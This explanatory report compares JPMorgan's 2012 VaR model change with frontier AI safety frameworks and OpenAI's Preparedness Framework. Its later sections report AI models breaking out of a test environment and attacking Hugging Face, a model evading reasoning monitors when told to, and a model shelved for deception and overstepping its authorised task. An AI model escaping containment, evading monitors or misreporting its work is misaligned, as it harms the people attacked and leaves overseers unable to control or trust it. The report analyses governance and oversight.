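Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The movement should be the change, 10, divided by the average of the two rates, 105, which is 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, 210, so it would record 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every movement.

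The task force concluded that the spreadsheet error had probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered VaR, but it could not establish when the error was introduced or whether it affected every contract. The error therefore may not account for the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, especially since the office had expected the new method to reduce VaR substantially anyway.

### What the evidence shows about intent

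The office had respectable reasons for wanting a new model. It had begun work on one in 2011, before the breach. Its staff thought the old model exaggerated the portfolio's risk, and new capital rules were coming. They also told the bank's leaders that the change would align the office's method with the investment bank's.

The task force found much evidence of haste. The analyst who built the VaR model had never built one before and had little support. The Model Review Group noticed that the manual process was "error prone" and made automation part of an action plan, but it approved the model without establishing that the office could automate the process in time. Nobody later checked whether the office had done so. The reviewers also did little back-testing, which means comparing a model's past figures with the losses that followed.

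Other evidence suggests that people in the office wanted a lower number. The analyst worked for the office's trading side, whose managers pressed the reviewers to finish while the limit was in breach. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. In March the analyst circulated ideas for "optimizing" the capital that regulators would require for the portfolio. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the bank had let the office raise limits and change models when it should have reduced its risk.

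The office clearly wanted a lower VaR, but there is no good evidence that anyone set out to produce a false one. The traders could have believed that the old figure was too high and also found that belief convenient, which would have made an error in their favour more likely to go unnoticed. The formula halved every movement and gave people the sort of result they expected, so they had little reason to check it. If it had doubled the movements instead, VaR would have jumped, the traders would have complained, and somebody would soon have searched the spreadsheets for a mistake.

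From January the traders gave their contracts more favourable values than the bank's usual method would have, which made their losses look smaller. American prosecutors charged two of them over these valuations in 2013 but dropped the charges in 2017. The traders' conduct makes an innocent explanation of the model change somewhat less likely, but their valuations were separate from the analyst's spreadsheet.

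### Why outsiders relied on the number

A bank's VaR mattered outside the bank because regulators used it in their own rules. In 1996 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on international standards, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. Supervisors could not easily work out the risk of thousands of contracts themselves, so they approved the banks' models and checked the results. This resembles the auditing that Power described.

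The Committee foresaw that banks might prefer models that made their risk look low. It required capital of at least three times the VaR figure, and raised the multiple to as much as four if losses exceeded VaR too often. But a lower estimate of volatility could still let a bank hold bigger positions with less capital. It could also make the bank look safer to shareholders, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted VaR as one way for companies to disclose their market risk.

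Capital rules also influenced the trades. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, a Risk.net article, reports that the bank's task force traced the loss to a misguided attempt to reduce risk-weighted assets while staying profitable. The traders were trying to improve that regulatory measure, and their trades pushed value-at-risk over its limit.

Outside scrutiny was weak until newspapers wrote about the London Whale in April. The bank's main federal supervisor had been told about the VaR breach and the new model that would end it, but did not follow up, according to the Senate subcommittee. The bank did not tell investors about the model before May, and in December 2012 it told the SEC that it had not been obliged to, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. The bank called the model an "interim change", which it had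 reversed by the time it filed its quarterly report. That may be a sound reading of the disclosure rules, but for nearly a month investors had a VaR figure about half the corrected one.

JPMorgan later paid about $920 million in fines to American and British authorities, and its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. The bank promised to control its models better, and a board committee asked for more systematic reports on how the bank approved models and responded to breaches of important limits. In December 2013 American regulators completed the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. The rule requires a bank that describes a trade as a hedge to be able to identify the specific risks the trade reduces.

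The Basel Committee also replaced VaR in its capital rules, under standards it agreed in 2016 and revised in 2019. It had published its first proposal in May 2012, a week before JPMorgan announced its loss, so the case did not start the reform. The new measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so unlike VaR it reflects how bad those days are. It would not have revealed the spreadsheet error, because halving the assumed deviation halves expected shortfall too. The reform's testing requirement is more relevant. Each trading desk's model must now pass regular tests against the desk's actual results, and a desk that fails must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula.

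### Telling a correction from an evasion

Someone who changes a risk measure may be trying to make it more accurate or to escape the action that the old result required, and the change alone doesn't show which. Any method under development has to change, and the NRC's reactor studies improved because people kept revising them. JPMorgan's return to its old model in May 2012 was also a revision, and it doubled the reported risk. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (Better Markets, 2013) reports that by April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for the same portfolio since January 2012. The bank said it wanted consistency with similar products. The same problem arises when an AI company such as Anthropic revises a threshold in its safety framework.

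Four kinds of evidence help to separate the two:

| Evidence | What one would expect of a correction | What happened at JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Work starts before the limit binds, and the limit stays in force until the new measure is ready | Work started in 2011, but approval came during the breach, after leaders had raised a limit |
| Who proposed it | Someone who gains nothing from a lower result | The office that was over its limit |
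| The old measure | It runs beside the new one for a time, and decision-makers see both | The April figure came from the new model alone |
| Independent validation | Reviewers test the measure against real results and can refuse it | A separate group reviewed it, saw problems and approved it anyway |

The timing of a model change is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks. A model that exaggerates risk will produce false breaches, and people are most likely to examine a model and find its faults when a limit is breached, so an honest correction may come at just as suspicious a time as an evasion. Who proposes the change isn't decisive either, since the people who work with a measure every day often know its faults best, but it should affect how closely reviewers look. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, argues that JPMorgan's process tested whether the new method was defensible and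 gave too little weight to who would benefit from it.

Running both measures is more useful because nobody has to guess at motives. If managers had seen $132 million and $66 million side by side every morning, someone would have had to explain the difference. Managers could also have applied the limit to the higher figure until they had an explanation. If the new model was right, the traders would have lost some profit, but if it was wrong, the bank would have been much safer.

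Back-testing could then have shown which figure was closer to the truth. Suppose the portfolio's real daily deviation was $80 million and the reported VaR was $66 million. Losses would exceed the VaR on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over a quarter of 62 trading days, that is about 13 days instead of 3, too large a difference to attribute to chance. But the test works only if the recorded daily losses are accurate, and JPMorgan's traders were understating them, so the reviewers would have needed prices from someone else.

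## Frontier AI safety frameworks: who asked for them and how they score

Banks were already calculating value at risk when regulators built it into capital rules. Frontier AI safety frameworks also went from voluntary practice to legal requirement, but more quickly. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. No law required either document. Two years later, California required large developers to publish a framework.

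### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers, to protect the models' weights, and to report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

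Companies were asked for safety frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there agreed to publish one before the next summit, in Paris. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dated its draft 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six other signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had still not published a framework.

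The timing suggests that many companies wrote a framework because governments had asked for one by a certain date. A framework written for that reason can still constrain a company, just as the cost-benefit test that Congress imposed on the US Army engineers came to constrain them.

### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Companies also want to impress the people they hope to hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes recruits as central to making AI safer, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

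In Amodei's account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and becomes known for it. People with offers from several companies choose Anthropic partly for that reason. When they accept, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy, and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry.

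This is a legitimacy mechanism because rivals adopt the practice to keep the approval of people they depend on. Meyer and Rowan thought such practices spread whether or not they work, but Amodei expects this one to reduce risk across the industry.

Whether it does probably depends on what X is. Suppose Anthropic publishes a filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents, and a rival copies it purely to please recruits. The rival's motive hardly matters, because it has a working filter. But if X is a policy document, the rival can copy it without changing its decisions. Job candidates can easily check whether a company has a safety framework, but not whether its executives follow it.

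Unlike most outside audiences, recruits soon become insiders. An engineer who joined because of a promise to test models thoroughly will notice if the testing is rushed, and can complain or leave, whereas an inspector who visits once a year may never find out. Recruits are therefore a better check on decoupling than Meyer and Rowan's accrediting bodies, provided that the people who care about safety work close enough to the decisions to see them.

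The evidence for the mechanism is thin. It is Amodei's recollection, as chief executive, of his own company's influence, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way or how rivals carried them out. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies responded to public ratings, particularly where their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators. They also warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Amodei concedes that competition also drives a "race to the bottom", and in the same essay he calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing.

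### What the laws require

A law could require a company to publish a framework, to follow the framework it has published, or to keep its models below some level of risk. A company can meet the first requirement without changing anything it does. The second restricts the company only as much as the framework's wording does. The third is the only one that lets someone outside the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

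The European Union comes closest to the third. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks to assess and mitigate them. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) reports that signatories must also review the framework at least once a year and send the office each update within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. But the code largely lets each company define the level of risk it will accept.

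California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the first two duties. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it sets its capability thresholds, but the list of required contents doesn't specify where those thresholds should lie.

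The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. The NRC's limits on core damage, by contrast, are frequencies, so an operator can calculate a plant's core damage frequency and find that it exceeds them.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, according to a summary by the California Legislature. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation and note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators had reduced the maximum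 from $10 million in an earlier draft.

This gives the framework legal force it lacked in 2023, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can be fined if it promises to halt training when a model passes a particular test and then carries on, but it would be hard to fine if it had only promised to "consider appropriate measures". Vague wording would protect companies less if the law set a minimum standard.

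New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the version enacted in December 2025 as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm, which would be a rule about safety itself. As in California, the central duty in the amendment published by the New York State Senate is to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. A large developer also may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a state office, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

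New York opened its AI safety registration portal in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

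AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Britain moved away from detailed safety rules in 1974 for much the same reason, but the Nimrod safety case shows how the alternative to such rules can fail. California's legislators described published frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" that some developers followed inconsistently. They turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty without first establishing whether it had made anyone safer.

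### Grading what companies promise

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They used 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored the fourth, and two others checked the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

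Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion, wherever that provision came from:

| Area | Median score | Best existing provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
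| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because banks and airlines have had audit departments and risk committees for decades and an AI company could set them up without any new science. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks mention no internal audit of AI risk. Even the best provisions for risk analysis score badly, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. No company scored above 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate.

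The companies did best at saying how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for this. But most kept considerable discretion over pausing development. A clause-by-clause study of OpenAI's policy examines this discretion. Some companies also tie their standards to their rivals'. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, and Google DeepMind allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk.

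Whether a score of 34% is a failure depends on the standard. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious one, and they concede that AI risk management is young. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but Google DeepMind was well ahead in AI Lab Watch, a rating also based on other evidence. The Emirati company G42 came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped it write its framework. That needn't mean the scoring was biased, since people who know the criteria can write a document that meets them, but it does show that a company can improve its score by improving its drafting.

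On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. These companies may simply be more careful, but Stelling and colleagues point out that they may also be under less pressure to carry out what they promise. For example, a promise to withhold any model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't yet restrict a company whose models can't do so.

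### Checking promises against published evidence

The White House commitments are older, so there is more conduct to compare them with. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

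The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

The 17% reflects disclosure more than security. A company with excellent security might publish nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves, and would score zero. Some of the eleven also mostly don't develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. But the White House had set up no way to check the promises, so the public had little else to judge them by.

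Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, especially where the commitment changed what they did. This evidence is needed to show that the commitments affected decisions. A company that was already testing its models in June 2023 could sign a promise in July to test them and score full marks without changing anything.

### What happens when companies revise the text

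Grades also go out of date when companies rewrite their frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and tracked individual commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, about 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up slightly under half of all changes. But this count treats all commitments equally, and a new promise to hold workshops would not make up for dropping a promise to halt training.

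Zhu then compared each change with the company's own explanation of the revision, which was available for eight of the pairs. Companies gave no hint of 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not how it had changed. They were less open about weakening commitments, leaving 70% of weakenings wholly or partly unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

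In its 2025 revision, for instance, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that outsiders could have tested against a number with one that leaves more to the company's judgement. The old threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The new one referred only to "historical rates", although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

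Zhu considers whether the omissions are an accident of specialisation, since staff who write a summary may not know every detail that changed. That would explain why summaries omit changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the pattern better, but does not infer intent. The staff may be proudest of what they added. Language models did most of the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall direction, which held when other models repeated part of the work.

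SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it requires a company to justify a material modification to its framework within 30 days but not to list the commitments it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list that shows whether each change tightens or loosens a commitment. Outsiders could then at least ask about a loosened threshold.

### Reports that arrive after the model

Companies often publish their test results in a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing. The card is most useful to outsiders if it comes out with the model, while the company can still easily change its plans.

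Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. It told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

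Google's reply may be true about the testing. Its staff could have run every test in March and written up the results in April, in which case the delay did not affect the decision to release. But "experimental" describes only Google's plans for the model, and anyone who could have misused it in May already had the access to do so in March.

A second dispute concerned Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers. Such updates raise the question of when a change is large enough to need its own report. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which gives them a good deal of say in when they must report.

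### What a grade leaves out

Stelling and colleagues' scores for promising to publish risk assessments would have misled a reader about which of Google DeepMind and xAI was more likely to publish a model card. Google DeepMind scored 25%, because its framework did not commit to producing model cards, and xAI scored 75%. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, while xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although its framework promised to share test results.

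Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A company's grade will be too low if its terse public document omits careful internal procedures, and too high if nobody follows the detailed procedures it published. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. Even a company that follows its procedures may have set its thresholds too high to catch anything, and the grade won't reflect this because the criteria measure whether a procedure exists, not whether it is good.

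The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with help from more than 100 experts, finds that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and do not fully align with international risk-management standards. Few outside assessments test whether companies comply with their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised external audit exists.

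There is some evidence, beyond the framework documents themselves, that companies use their frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Their frameworks called for this, and it took effort. But the companies might have added the same safeguards without a framework, because they feared lawsuits or because their own scientists were alarmed. To find out, one would need to know what the testing staff told the executives and what the executives had planned to do before they heard it.

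## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company's testers report about a dangerous model, who advises on it and who decides what to do. The second version replaced the 2023 trial version in April 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the framework's highest level of danger for the first time, so we can now compare the text with what the company did.

### From test result to decision

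OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on this scale, and sets two thresholds for each:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
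| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

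OpenAI commits to not releasing a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development, because someone could misuse it or it could do damage from inside the company. The 2025 version did not specify which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

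When a new model is nearly ready for release, staff run automated tests on it. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. A high score alone doesn't determine the decision, because the group also considers how good the tests were.

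If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend releasing the model, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones. The framework gives no figure for how much remaining risk is too much, whereas the NRC sets numerical limits on core damage.

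The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decisions, and can make them without consulting the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show this. The announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would learn that the standard had dropped and why. But the clause allows OpenAI's standard to fall almost to that of its least careful rival. Anthropic has had similar clauses.

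### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026, five months after California began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices meet California's law and the European code of practice. OpenAI (2026) announced at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently.

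A respectable reason for having two documents is that California's law covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, so OpenAI would leave some of them out if it used only its own definition. But the division could also let OpenAI break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without a penalty, if regulators treat only the governance document as the framework that OpenAI must follow. Some defence contractors in the 1960s ran one system for the government and another for themselves. OpenAI's two documents have much more in common than those systems did, and outsiders can read both documents.

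### What the text compels

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory to examine how tightly the framework's wording binds the people it applies to. The theory comes from psychology and concerns what an object makes it possible for someone to do. On a road, for example, a sign requests that drivers slow down, a speed bump discourages them from driving fast, and a locked gate refuses to let them through.

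Coggins and colleagues sort provisions in the same way, by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demanding and refusing are the strongest because nobody can work around them. The same provision can affect people differently, so the researchers consider the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee separately.

One clause on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) states that OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". This *allows* the chief executive to bypass the group and *refuses* the group any power to block a decision. Another clause states that "where necessary, the Board may reverse a decision". Coggins and colleagues classify this as a *request* to intervene, since the board doesn't have to.

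"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" found that the framework requests evaluation of only a few of the 24 kinds of AI risk in MIT's catalogue, and demands evaluation of none. The framework also allows the chief executive to release models with dangerous abilities, especially if competitors have done so. The paper concludes that the framework does not guarantee that OpenAI will do anything to reduce risk.

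Coggins and colleagues are right about who makes the final decision, but part of their conclusion follows from their method. They stress that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file". No file can stop an executive from releasing a model, so almost any company's policy would fail the same test. Their tables also omit some of the firmest provisions, such as the rule that a model at High "must have" adequate safeguards before release. They would probably call that a request too, because the chief executive can override it. But this would give a firm rule and a mild suggestion the same label, even though an executive would find the rule harder to break.

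The 2025 version of the framework dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. Coggins and colleagues classify this as *encouraging* the release of models with medium abilities, but *allowing* seems more accurate, since removing a label that had no effect gives nobody a new reason to release anything.

A policy can also guide people without compelling them. The NRC's guide to licence changes only describes what the agency will "normally" consider, but operators and regulators have used it since 1998. OpenAI's framework sets out in advance which dangers staff test for, who receives the results and what the advisers have to judge. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled it might have to explain the decision to them. But officials can use their discretion badly, as they did at Davis-Besse,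 so the wording of such a policy isn't enough to show how much it affects decisions.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for instance by breaking out of the systems that monitor it.

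Gallagher describes what happened next in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. OpenAI's safety report began by announcing that the company was activating the safeguards that went with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks on their own, an ability it had no robust way to test.

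The framework partly supports OpenAI, because its description of the danger mentions models that combine hacking skill with such autonomy. But the list of required safeguards beside that description doesn't make autonomy a condition. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, and theirs is the more natural reading.

OpenAI's interpretation also has a practical flaw. If a safeguard is necessary only when a model has an ability that nobody can measure, testers can never show that the safeguard is necessary. The rule would take effect only if OpenAI, when unsure, assumed that the model had the ability.

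The High rating led OpenAI to activate some safeguards for this release, but the misalignment requirement did not control the release decision. OpenAI settled the meaning of the rule when a strict reading could have delayed a product, and no independent body could overrule the company. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since people often discover that a rule is unclear only when they first have to apply it. JPMorgan's staff likewise had reasons to question their old model when it put them over the limit. Gallagher is a critic of OpenAI, but the most damaging evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety report.

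### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused the kind of harm that misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent. During a test of their hacking ability, they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks.

A few weeks later, staff were testing Astra, a newer model that had not been involved. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development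 until it had the right safeguards.

The attack and the rating came so close together that it is hard to tell which caused the delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, helps separate their effects. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the training and internal uses it thought riskiest. The attack led it to extend monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for its strongest models, and to isolate risky work better. The possible Critical rating led it to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and to require the strictest security for work on the model. Many Astra projects were still waiting to meet those requirements in mid-August.

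These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and its largest planned training run of this kind did not restart until 28 August. A company that wanted only to look careful could have published a reassuring statement for far less. This is good evidence that OpenAI used the framework to make decisions, although the attack might have led it to take many of the same precautions anyway.

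OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient under the framework. In testing, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical.

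OpenAI did not strictly follow the 2025 text, which promised to halt development until the company had specified safeguards for a Critical model. It paused only the work that did not meet its new rules. That may be a fair reading of the promise if the new rules count as the missing specification, but OpenAI was then writing the standard when it already had a finished model to judge by it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August it still described the update as a future step. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to slow down but did not set a fixed test for when it could speed up again.

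That left much to judgement, and the evidence on safeguards was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to overstep safety restrictions, but also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's leaders could reasonably have thought the first result outweighed the second, but without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody else could check whether it did.

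### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

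The framework could have led to this decision. If GPT-6.1 was also Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards against the model acting on its own. The framework lists good alignment as one basis for claiming that these safeguards are adequate, and the two results would have weakened that claim.

But the framework measures dangerous abilities and doesn't require a new model to be at least as well aligned as the last one. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests a newer standard. In August, OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. By September, it also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. So the decision probably came from internal standards that outsiders could not read in full.

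Outside pressure may also have played a part. The attack on Hugging Face was only two months old, and withdrawing a model was a good way to show that the company had learned from it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) was one of many news reports about the decision. But if OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might not have known how it compared with its predecessor on those two evaluations. The simplest explanation is that the results persuaded the company's leaders. If so, safety tests changed a major decision, but the published framework may have had little to do with it.

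### New rules for training

OpenAI's later documents deal more with how the company trains and uses models internally. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced training run before continuing it. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who complained that AI developers start their safety cases only once a model is finished.

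In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the process the company was already using, which covers research, use inside the company, and release. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), because the July attack showed that isolated computers alone could not contain the models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that the company trains models without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order research systems to stop a model's output, which takes no more than 35 seconds.

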